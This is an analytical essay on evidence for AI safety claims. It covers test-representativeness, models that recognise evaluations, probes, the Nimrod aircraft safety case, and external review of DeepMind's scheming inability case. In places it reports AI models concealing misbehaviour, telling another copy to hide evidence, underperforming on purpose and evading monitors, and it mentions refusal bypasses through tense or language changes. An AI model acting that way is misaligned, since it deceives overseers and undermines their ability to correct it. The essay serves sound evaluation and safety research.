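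Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording or meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This difference would weaken a safety claim about ordinary conversations. But most users aren't trying to cause harm, and test designers want their prompts to resemble attacks. To find out whether they do, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

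OpenAI has a more direct way to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how the company took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply for each. An automated system then labelled the new replies. From those labels, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a random sample of 520 replies would contain no violation about 96% of the time.

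OpenAI checked the method by replaying conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had done. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. This is good evidence about the simulation, because the forecasts could have been badly wrong. But the check leaves some assumptions untested. The new model writes only the last reply, so it can't lead the conversation somewhere GPT-5.5 wouldn't have. The sample also excludes conversations that contain images, and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A catastrophe that has never happened in a past conversation may not appear in a replay either.

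The same document reports results on prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that the error rates on these prompts don't represent normal traffic. The replayed conversations are better for estimating how often users will see a bad reply, while the hard prompts are better for checking whether the model has improved on known weaknesses.

### If the model recognises the test

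Even a test sample that matches real use perfectly could mislead if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and saw it reason about the evaluation environment, but didn't report how often this happened. Knowing how often the model recognises a test would help a reviewer only if she also knew how much its behaviour changes when it does.

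A model might fail once in 1,000 trials in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine out of ten test prompts, each independently of the others, it will fail about once in 10,000 test trials. The likelihood ratio from 3,000 trials without a failure, comparing a model that never fails with this one, is then about 1.35. It would be about 20 if the model recognised none of the tests. Testers could compensate by running ten times as many trials.

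More test prompts can strengthen the evidence of safety only up to a limit if an unsafe model might recognise the whole test at once, perhaps from the software it runs in, and behave well throughout. If there is a 50% chance of this, a safe model is at most twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, however many prompts are used. The same limit applies when the oracle, the check that decides whether each test was passed, has a 50% chance of being broken and passing everything. When a developer reports that a model recognised a certain share of test prompts, a reviewer should therefore ask whether those prompts were scattered through the tests or came from the same few test environments.

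Kaur points out that using several kinds of test may not help, because if the model adopts one strategy whenever it thinks someone is testing it, all the tests measure that strategy. Positive controls also become less reliable, because the model that testers know to be dangerous may show its abilities while the model under test hides them.

METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and that OpenAI caught incidents inside the company and told METR about them. To METR, this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence.

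The worry about future models is sound, because detected misbehaviour would fall if models improved, but also if they became better at hiding it. The reassurance about the present model is weaker, because METR knows only about incidents that left something to examine. These incidents show that OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour, but provide less evidence about whether it would catch a careful attempt. METR itself says that ordinary testing before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade the monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

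### Why look inside the model?

If a model's behaviour in tests is doubtful evidence, researchers can try to find out how the model produces it by looking for mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about the representations and computations inside the model. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) traces the habit of relying on outputs alone to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of their behaviour. Konigsberg argues that this choice has constrained AI research ever since by limiting what counts as evidence.

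*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a more specific reason to look inside. It argues that how much behaviour reveals depends on what we already know about the system. Its framework has these ingredients:

- prior probabilities for the different ways in which the system might be doing the task;
- the probability of the observed behaviour under each of them, which depends on what the task demands;
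- auxiliary factors, which affect performance without being part of the ability in question.

Since nobody knows exactly which auxiliary factors were present, the evaluator averages over them. If H is a hypothesis about how the system works, E is the behaviour and each a is a possible state of the auxiliary factors, then

P(E | H) = Σ P(E | H and a) × P(a | H).

Psychologists know a good deal about the strategies people are likely to use and about auxiliary factors such as attention, motivation and the limits of memory, so a well-designed experiment can rule out most explanations of a person's behaviour. Researchers have weak priors about what strategies training produces in language models. They also know less about the auxiliary factors, which include the prompt's format, the way the model splits text into tokens, and what was in its training data. Several explanations therefore fit the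 same behaviour, and the paper concludes that mechanistic evidence can distinguish between them.

For example, a model may refuse a harmful request because it represents the request as harmful, or because the wording resembles requests it learned to refuse in training. The reason matters for safety because published attacks, cited by Kaur, got around refusals by putting a request into the past tense or another language.

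Suppose testers reword 100 harmful requests and a model refuses them all. In this invented example, a model that represents harm has a 95% chance of refusing every request. A model that only matches wording also has a 95% chance if the reworded requests are close to its training data, but a 5% chance if they aren't. A reviewer who thinks it 80% likely that they are close should put the wording-matcher's chance of refusing every request at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.77. The likelihood ratio in favor of the model representing harm is then 0.95 / 0.77, or about 1.2. If she learns that the reworded requests are nothing like the training data, the ratio rises to 0.95 / 0.05, or 19.

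Behavioural evidence is weak here because the reviewer doesn't know what was in the training data, and she could strengthen it by finding out. The advantage of mechanistic evidence may shrink as researchers learn more about auxiliary factors. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) warns that these factors can also make a model fail at something it is able to do. If a safety case relies on a model's failures, the dangerous mistake is to treat such a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

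### Why internal evidence still needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence also leaves too many explanations open. Their paper is about whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but the argument applies to many safety claims as well.

One main example is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They feed the model sentences that they have labelled true or false and record its activity. Then they test whether the probe can predict the labels from the activity alone. If it can, they may conclude that the model represents truth.

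But the labels may fit more than one concept. Most true sentences in such a set are also widely believed by experts, so the probe may have picked up expert belief instead of truth. Friedman and Duede also cite an early probe that failed on sentences with negations. Later probes did better, but researchers still disagree about what they show.

Even a probe that tracks what the model treats as true might not be detecting beliefs. People sometimes accept a statement for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance varies with the stakes. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede make a similar point about biology, borrowed from a well-known neuroscience article, when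 they say that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

They want researchers to start from behaviour across many kinds of conversation, with different tools, instructions and histories. They want the tests to be "severe", the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They accept that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and see the resulting slow progress as an advantage.

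The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The ICML paper says that behavioural evidence is often not enough to choose between explanations of how a language model works, and Friedman and Duede say the same of evidence from current internal methods. They don't reject internal methods, only the idea that these could supply most of the evidence. Their own proposal has difficulty with models that recognise tests. An unsafe model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would pass, so the test would not be severe. Friedman and Duede raise this problem but leave open how to design tests that allow for it.

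Internal evidence could help show whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Researchers could look for activity that occurs when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, its good test results deserve less weight. If nothing changes, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity, so they should first try the method on a model they have trained to behave badly only outside tests.

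The probe's results also depend on how the researchers labelled its examples. If they labelled a model's replies as honest because the model had behaved well in the earlier tests, a model that recognised those tests could mislead the probe too. The probe and the tests would then agree, but a reviewer should not count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

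## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case whose main assumption went unexamined

A long record of real use seems to avoid the main weakness of tests, which is that test conditions stand in for real ones. By 2005 the Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, for about 30 years. That year, engineers finished a safety case which concluded that the aircraft was safe. Eighteen months later, on 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

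Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister with long experience of aviation cases, investigated the loss for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). After becoming a judge, he revisited the case for nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Fuel had escaped onto a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees, in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire extinguisher. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* dates the design flaws behind the fire to 1969, 1979 and 1989. The 1989 flaw came with permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, and XV230 had just refuelled that way when the fire broke out.

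### Four years of paperwork

The Nimrod was decades old when work on its safety case began, so the engineers were assessing a design they could do little to change. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, working with a project team from the Ministry of Defence. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

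The engineers had to list the hazards, rate each one and show what kept it under control. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that the work on them was unfinished, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, which covered the kind of fire that destroyed XV230. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it did not tell the ministry how much remained to be done.

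Haddon-Cave reports that the ministry signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption, held throughout the project, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became an exercise in ticking boxes. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task was to show from documents that the aircraft was safe, and nobody set out to find gaps. Haddon-Cave calls this kind of work "archaeology", because the documents often date from the original design and at best describe the aircraft as it left the factory.

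### What 30 years of flying could show

The belief was not foolish, since a service record can be good evidence. Nobody involved seems to have written the reasoning out, but in the form that McCardel and colleagues recommend, it would look something like this:

- X: The Nimrod has flown successfully for 30 years.
- B1: Today's aircraft are like the ones that built up the record, in every respect that affects the risk of fire.
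- B2: Crews fly and maintain them much as they did before.
- B3: The record contains no warning signs of a serious fire.
- B4: The record is long enough to reveal a danger of the size that matters.
- Therefore, very likely, Y: The Nimrod is safe to fly now.

B1 was false. Engineers had modified the aircraft in about 1979 and again in about 1989. Flights made before the aircraft had refuelling equipment are hardly evidence about fuel escaping from that equipment. The aircraft were also wearing out, and the ministry kept postponing their retirement.

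B2 was false as well. From the late 1990s the RAF used its Nimrods much more heavily, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and maintaining them became harder. A 1998 report had warned about the strain of keeping an old aircraft flying with shrinking resources. *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the review, concludes that managers did not pay enough attention to this warning.

B3 was false too, and hardly anyone had checked it. Nimrods leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard the leaks as normal because no disaster had followed. The same chapter criticises managers for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past failures of the hot-air ducts. In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. A fire needs both fuel and something hot enough to light it. The leaks and duct failures showed that these two conditions kept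 occurring separately, but people who counted only fires saw a good record.

How much the record supports Y depends heavily on these premises, as an invented fleet shows. Suppose it has flown 200,000 hours without losing an aircraft to fire. A reviewer compares two possibilities: that such a loss happens on average once in a million hours, or once in 50,000. If losses occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of a clean record is

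P(no losses) = e^(−hours × rate).

This comes to 82% for the safer fleet and 1.8% for the more dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is about 45, so a reviewer who started at even odds ends up 98% confident that the fleet is the safer one.

Suppose instead that only 10,000 of those hours came after the fleet reached its present age, equipment and pattern of use, and that the earlier hours are no guide to the present risk. With the same accurate logbooks, the two chances become 99% and 82%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the reviewer's confidence reaches only 55%.

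B4 can fail even when all 200,000 hours count. A clean record over that many hours is again only about 1.2 times as likely if the loss rate is one in a million hours as if it is one in 500,000, so it hardly distinguishes the two rates. The Nimrod's defenders would have needed to say how small a risk they were claiming before anyone could judge whether 30 years was long enough.

Haddon-Cave reviewed the safety case after the accident, when a bad assumption is much easier to spot. Other engineers must have judged old aircraft safe and turned out to be right. But the modifications, leaks, heavier use and burst duct were all on record before XV230's last flight, so somebody could have asked in 2005 whether the Nimrod's past flights were still a guide to its future ones.

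### Unfinished work is a different fault

Leaving hazards open and unclassified was a separate failure from trusting the service record, although each probably made the other more likely. BAE Systems could have closed every hazard by citing 30 years of successful flying, and the safety case would still have relied on an assumption nobody had examined. Its engineers could also have distrusted the record but left hazards open because they ran out of time.

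The remedies differ too. A reader with no knowledge of aircraft could have found the unfinished work by counting the open entries in the hazard log, but finding the false assumption required someone who knew how the aircraft had changed and asked whether the changes mattered.

A completed entry can even hide the problem. Army Technology reports that Baber, who led the ministry's project team, said in evidence that the possibility of an explosion in the compartment where it happened had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. A reader might at least question a blank in that column, but "improbable" looks like an answer, even though the study of leaks and duct failures that might have justified it was missing.

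### Four tests for an assumption

The Nimrod case suggests that an assumption should pass four tests before anyone relies on it: someone has stated it, it has its own support, someone free to reject it has challenged it, and people recheck it when conditions change.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue for openly stating the assumptions behind tests of AI models. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was hard to dispute because it was vague. Had the safety case stated the assumption that "flights before 1989 are a good guide to the risk of fire today", an engineer at Kinloss could have quickly disputed it.

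Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to justify each assumption. The justification has to be independent of the claim, as Wylie required of archaeologists. The argument is circular if the only reason to think the old flights are relevant is that the aircraft is evidently still safe.

The safety researcher Tim Kelly, whose list of traps Haddon-Cave recommends, supports the challenge. Kelly says that a safety case needs one person with the skill to develop it and another with the skill to criticise its assumptions, and that the critic's skills are too often missing. The freedom to reject matters as much as the skill, because objections change nothing if nobody has to answer them (Longino asked the same of scientific communities). The review itself exercised this freedom. Pennington points out that it had no statutory powers, worked in the ministry's own premises and borrowed some of the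 ministry's staff, but what it concluded and whom it named leave him in no doubt that it was independent.

The Ministry of Defence procedure *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires regular reviews of the hazard log. Engineers should also update the log when a change to the design, procedures or operating environment reveals a new hazard. By that standard, the refuelling equipment, the heavier flying and the rupture on XV227 were each a reason to re-examine hazard H73.

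An assumption can pass all four tests and still be false. Even if Hertz had stated and defended his assumption about the gas in his tube, and his colleagues had challenged it, they might not have had a pump good enough to show that he was wrong. Passing the tests makes it reasonable to rely on an assumption, though how strong the support has to be depends on the decision.

### Separating the risk from the confidence

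There are three proposals for putting tests like these into practice. In the oldest, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon (2011) suggested that engineers split the usual single argument in two. Hawkins explains the idea again in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) and builds a longer procedure around it.

The risk argument contains only what has a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. For an insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The claims below it are that the makers have reduced each of three risks as far as is reasonably practicable: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Separate confidence arguments give the reasons for trusting the risk argument. For example, one might justify trust in the tools and processes that produced the evidence about low blood sugar. A label on the diagram,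 called an assurance claim point, marks the place in the risk argument that each confidence argument supports.

Hawkins complains that the usual mixture of risk and confidence arguments produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose sight of the main risks. Separating the two would also have stopped engineers from citing the Nimrod's thirty years of successful flying in the risk argument as a reason to think it safe, because that record is not part of the chain of causes that leads from fuel to fire. They would have had to say what kept fuel away from the hot pipe. They could have cited past leaks as evidence, but they would have had to explain, in a confidence argument attached at that point, why old leak records applied to the current aircraft.

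The weakness is that authors write a confidence argument only where they see a need for one. People who thought the Nimrod safe anyway would have seen little need. Hawkins's newer procedure partly deals with this by making authors pause after each layer of the risk argument to look for rebutting and undercutting defeaters. It then includes an independent review and rules for updating the safety case. This is sensible, but authors can search half-heartedly for challenges to their own work, and the procedure then relies on the independent reviewer to find them.

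### Making AI developers declare their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to make the declaration compulsory. Their proposal is aimed at the usual way of testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, they restrict it. If it can't, they treat it as safe in that respect.

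Failing at the proxy implies failing at the real task only if the real task requires success at the proxy. A model that fails a test of writing computer viruses might still break into a network by persuading an employee to give it a password.

Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions for existing models. They think developers' chances of justifying these assumptions depend on who might cause the harm.

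| Assumption | When people misuse the model | When the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, if they can find every route that attackers would | May be much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable, with expert knowledge of the threat | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
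| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators have better access than the public | Currently unclear how anyone could justify it |

The difference in the last row arises because evaluators testing for misuse only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and they can have advantages such as a version without safety training. When they test for what a model could do on its own, they have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and it may be underperforming on purpose.

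Forecasts about future models require further assumptions. Developers often plan to stop when a model shows a precursor, a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor appears far enough ahead of the dangerous ability. Suppose a developer runs tests after each fourfold increase in the computing power used for training, but the dangerous ability needs only twice as much as the precursor. A model could then gain both abilities between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart say that no existing method predicts the size of this gap, or even whether there is one.

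METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on a similar assumption, that the model had not broken the long-term trend. Unlike the Nimrod team, METR stated its assumption openly.

Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication would help attackers. Outside experts would assess the assumptions, and regulators could stop development if a justification were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

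This proposal does well on stating, supporting and challenging assumptions, and it attaches a consequence to failure, which the Nimrod's sign-off lacked. But Barnett and Thiergart also say that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions. Taken literally, the rule would halt the development of any high-risk system whose safety depends on them. They may well think that is the right outcome. A regulator who disagrees will be tempted to accept weak justifications, and the published list could then reassure people much as the Nimrod's paperwork did. The proposal also gives little detail on what happens after approval. An assumption that experts accepted may be false within months if somebody finds a new way to draw out a model's abilities.

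### An owner for every assumption

*Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight* (Mistry, 2026) examines what happens to assumptions over time in NASA's Artemis campaign to return people to the Moon. NASA published the paper in its technical series, but Mistry wrote it as an intern and proposes a discipline the agency might adopt, so it shouldn't be taken as NASA policy.

Mistry worries most about drift, in which an assumption enters a project as a provisional judgement, other decisions come to depend on it, and people eventually treat it as established. A guess about when a supplier's lander will be ready can become a premise of the test plan. People can take a successful demonstration as proof that the equipment is ready for regular use, or a crew's safe return as proof that the next, riskier mission will be safe. The Nimrod's leaks fit this pattern, which Mistry finds in the losses of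 Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia, where people had grown used to the warning signs.

Ordinary checks can miss drift, because a system can meet all its documented requirements while relying on an outdated assumption about how people will use it. Mistry therefore wants engineers to manage any assumption that affects the crew's survival as they would a piece of equipment. Each assumption should have an owner, a standard of evidence, events that trigger a review, criteria for retiring it, and a way to raise concerns with someone more senior.

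An entry for the Nimrod might have looked like this:

- Assumption: Escaped fuel is very unlikely to reach a hot duct.
- Owner: The chief engineer for the fleet.
- Evidence required: Leak and duct records from aircraft with the current equipment, including any trend with age.
- Review when: The RAF changes how often the aircraft refuel in the air, extends their service life, or has a duct fail.
- Retire when: Engineers have moved or shielded the duct, so that nobody needs the assumption any more.
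- Take concerns to: An officer who can ground the fleet.

Under this proposal, the rupture on XV227 would have triggered a review in November 2004, and one named person would have been responsible for it. This is the best of the three proposals on rechecking. Artemis badly needs it because its assumptions span NASA, several companies and other countries, and one organisation can easily rely on an assumption that another has dropped without saying so.

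However, Mistry's argument rests on past accidents, and in hindsight it is easy to find an assumption that a register would have caught. It is harder to know how many entries a register for a campaign as large as Artemis would hold, or whether anybody would read them. The Nimrod's hazard log listed the fatal hazard before the accident.

### Where can justification stop?

The evidence in that imaginary entry depends on further assumptions, such as that mechanics recorded every leak. If those assumptions need evidence too, there is no end to the evidence required. Longino made this point about science, and Graydon and Holloway noticed that an engineer can always replace an item of evidence with more argument. An objector could conclude that the four tests are either impossible to meet or met by any assumption people agree to stop questioning.

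Each of the three proposals offers a partial reply. Hawkins asks for a confidence argument only where the risk argument needs one. Mistry wants the rigour to be proportional to the consequences if the assumption failed. Barnett and Thiergart require very high probability, not certainty, so experts can stop examining an assumption once it meets that standard.

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, discusses another rule, the McDermid Square, which comes from a Ministry of Defence standard. The square plots how new the problem is against how new the solution is. The newer they are, the more argument and evidence engineers must supply, and the more independent the scrutiny must be. This would demand a great deal of AI developers, which seems right. But the Nimrod shows how the rule can fail. A 30-year-old aircraft looks very familiar, so it would get the least scrutiny unless somebody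 counted its new equipment and new missions as novelty. The people who already thought the aircraft safe were the least likely to do that.

A better reply is that an inquiry only has to go far enough to settle the decision. In the invented fleet, suppose the reviewer isn't sure whether all 200,000 hours are relevant or only 10,000. If the board starts from even odds that the fleet is the safer one and needs to be 80% confident, she needs to be about 75% sure that all the hours are relevant. If she is 90% sure, and nothing she could realistically learn about the logbooks would take her below 80%, she can stop, because investigating further wouldn't change the board's decision. But if the board needs 95% confidence, she has to be about 97% sure. At 90%, she must either investigate further or advise against flying.

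This reply doesn't remove the regress, since her 90% is a judgement and somebody could ask for its basis. But it does show that some stopping points are better than others. The Nimrod team stopped when an hour with the crews at Kinloss, or a look at what had happened to XV227, could still have reversed the decision. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no such obvious place to look. Reasonable estimates may then fall on both sides of the threshold however long people argue, and the board has to decide without the assurance it wanted.

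### Do safety cases make anything safer?

The claim that safety cases improve safety also needs evidence, and Buhl and colleagues conceded that there is little. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, examined this evidence and found that the main study of the question relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. They called reports of large projects that succeeded with safety cases "little more than detailed anecdotes".

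Part of the reason is confidentiality and the rarity of accidents, which Graydon and Holloway noted. Habli and colleagues add that nobody wants to pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. Most other safety methods also lack good evidence. Safety cases therefore need to be compared with alternatives that would take the same money and effort, such as detailed design rules written for one industry.

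The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that safety cases may do harm, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod safety case is a good example of what worries her. Haddon-Cave came to believe that military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false security. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" to remind authors that their purpose was to manage risk. Renaming them would help only a little, since a team can assume that its risks are under control as easily as it can assume that its aircraft is safe.

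Yet Haddon-Cave also calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and his review concluded that a careful one would have saved XV230. He may be right, because the people preparing the safety case were supposed to look for hazards like H73. But a careful inspection of the fuel system might have saved the aircraft without any safety case, so the accident can't show which method is better. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod, and the safety case guide from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the review's findings. The review's influence on this guidance isn't evidence that accidents have become rarer.

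Habli and colleagues propose studies that would trace the effect of a safety case step by step. In one, researchers would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that the DO-178C guidelines call for. They would count the safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues expect the form of the argument to matter little for a conventional braking system and more for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself, because engineers have less experience with such aircraft.

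They admit that such a study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it. Researchers could get a result sooner by interviewing and observing people to find out whether the work had improved their understanding of how the system could fail. Had researchers done this at Kinloss in 2005, more than a year before the accident, they would have learned that hardly anyone there had heard of the safety case.

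## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside reviewers

In April 2026, a team of six outsiders published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The team had no accident to work from, unlike Haddon-Cave, who already knew which hazard had destroyed the Nimrod when he read its safety case.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model Google released that year, is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned aims, which are aims the developer didn't intend.

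### Two abilities, at least one of them missing

Phuong and colleagues argue that even if the model were misaligned, it would lack an ability it needed to scheme. They don't try to show that the model has good aims, which would be much harder. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains the two abilities in question. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. The main threats are sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

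As Barrett and colleagues set it out, the argument is:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
- Therefore: Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

This is deductive, as Rushby would want, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

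The stealth half of the first premise relies on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues say that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If AI agents work under similar oversight, they would need similar skill to escape it. Despite its name, the inability argument therefore depends on the overseers as well as on what the model can't do. For the situational awareness half, Phuong and colleagues appeal to expert consensus.

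To support the second premise, Phuong and colleagues used five proxy tasks for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. The stealth tasks are proxies for abilities such as covering one's tracks, evading a monitor, and influencing people's decisions without their noticing. Most of the awareness tasks are proxies for the ability to notice a restriction on oneself and remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks by the researchers' standard.

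Its successor did about as well. According to Google DeepMind, an early version of Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth tasks and three of eleven awareness tasks, which was broadly similar to the Gemini 2.5 models. (The company's report gives the number of stealth tasks as five in one place and four in another.)

Because the model needs both stealth and awareness to scheme, showing that it lacks either one is enough. This makes the argument more robust if the two sets of results are unlikely to be wrong together. If there were a 10% chance that the model had enough stealth and an independent 10% chance that it had enough awareness, the chance that it had both would be only 1%. But if either set of results is most likely to mislead because the model was hiding what it can do, it was probably hiding both abilities, and the chance is nearer 10%. Barrett and colleagues cite guidance that discourages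 "either will do" arguments because adequate confidence often requires both halves. They would have Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

### Did anyone rely on it?

The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research, and there are signs of both. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model, lists deceptive alignment among the dangerous capabilities the company tested for, and the reviewers found that the model's official description cites the safety case. However, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and did not tie them to any explicit rule for accepting risk.

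Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Once testers have found that a model sometimes deceives people, its developer has to argue for safety from the model's limited capabilities or from monitoring by people and other systems.

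Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case as if it supported a decision to deploy. Though harsh for a research paper, this standard is fair for the reasoning, because Google DeepMind later used the same reasoning about a model it released.

### Four person-months of looking for holes

Each of the six reviewers worked about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Mary Phuong clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before they started, and the company was able to comment on a draft near the end.

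The outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented. Each first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then examined the scope of the top claim, checked the logic of each step, listed ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and weighed the test results. They also built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. To counter the bias that worries Nancy Leveson, they followed her advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

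They also modeled the whole system that a company would deploy. It has eleven components, including the language model, its memory and tools, the software that gives it tasks, the monitors, and the people who approve its work. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examine the language model.

Much of this work filled gaps in what Google DeepMind had published. For example, Phuong and colleagues don't define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The safety case covers "internal deployment", but Phuong and colleagues don't specify whether that means Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

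### What the test results support

For each claim, two of the reviewers considered how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They gave their answers in words, on a scale from strong confirmation through moderate, weak and neutral to disconfirmation. They thought numbers would be highly subjective, and several of the tests overlap. More importantly, the main disagreements were about whether the tasks measure the right thing and whether the results carry over to real use.

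| Claim in the safety case | How far the evidence confirms it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderately |
| The model does worse than people on those tasks | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| The model fails those tasks | Moderately |
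| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

The reviewers found moderate support for claims about how the model performed on these tests, but weak support for claims about what it could do in a real deployment.

Part of the explanation is proxy validity, meaning how well a task measures the ability it stands for. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tasks, covering tracks and evading a monitor, did much to support the claim. A model could do badly on a long task involving hidden rule-breaking because it plans poorly, which would show little about its stealth. The reviewers aren't quite consistent about two other tasks. When weighing the evidence, they treat the results as barely informative, but in a counter-case they count them as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim.

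Nine of the eleven awareness tasks involve the same basic discovery, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Failing all eleven is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is unaware than it would be if the tasks were independent. Suppose an aware model would fail each test half the time and an unaware model would always fail. Eleven independent failures would then give a likelihood ratio of 2,048 in favour of the model being unaware, but three would give only 8.

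The other part is transfer, or how far test results carry over to deployment. A company may connect the model to tools, a memory and software that breaks large jobs into steps. The reviewers argue that these additions can supply some of the ability the model lacked in testing. A model that couldn't work out where it was running may infer it from its instructions, or gradually from notes it made in earlier sessions. It may also take a series of steps that each look harmless but add up to something no monitor would have allowed.

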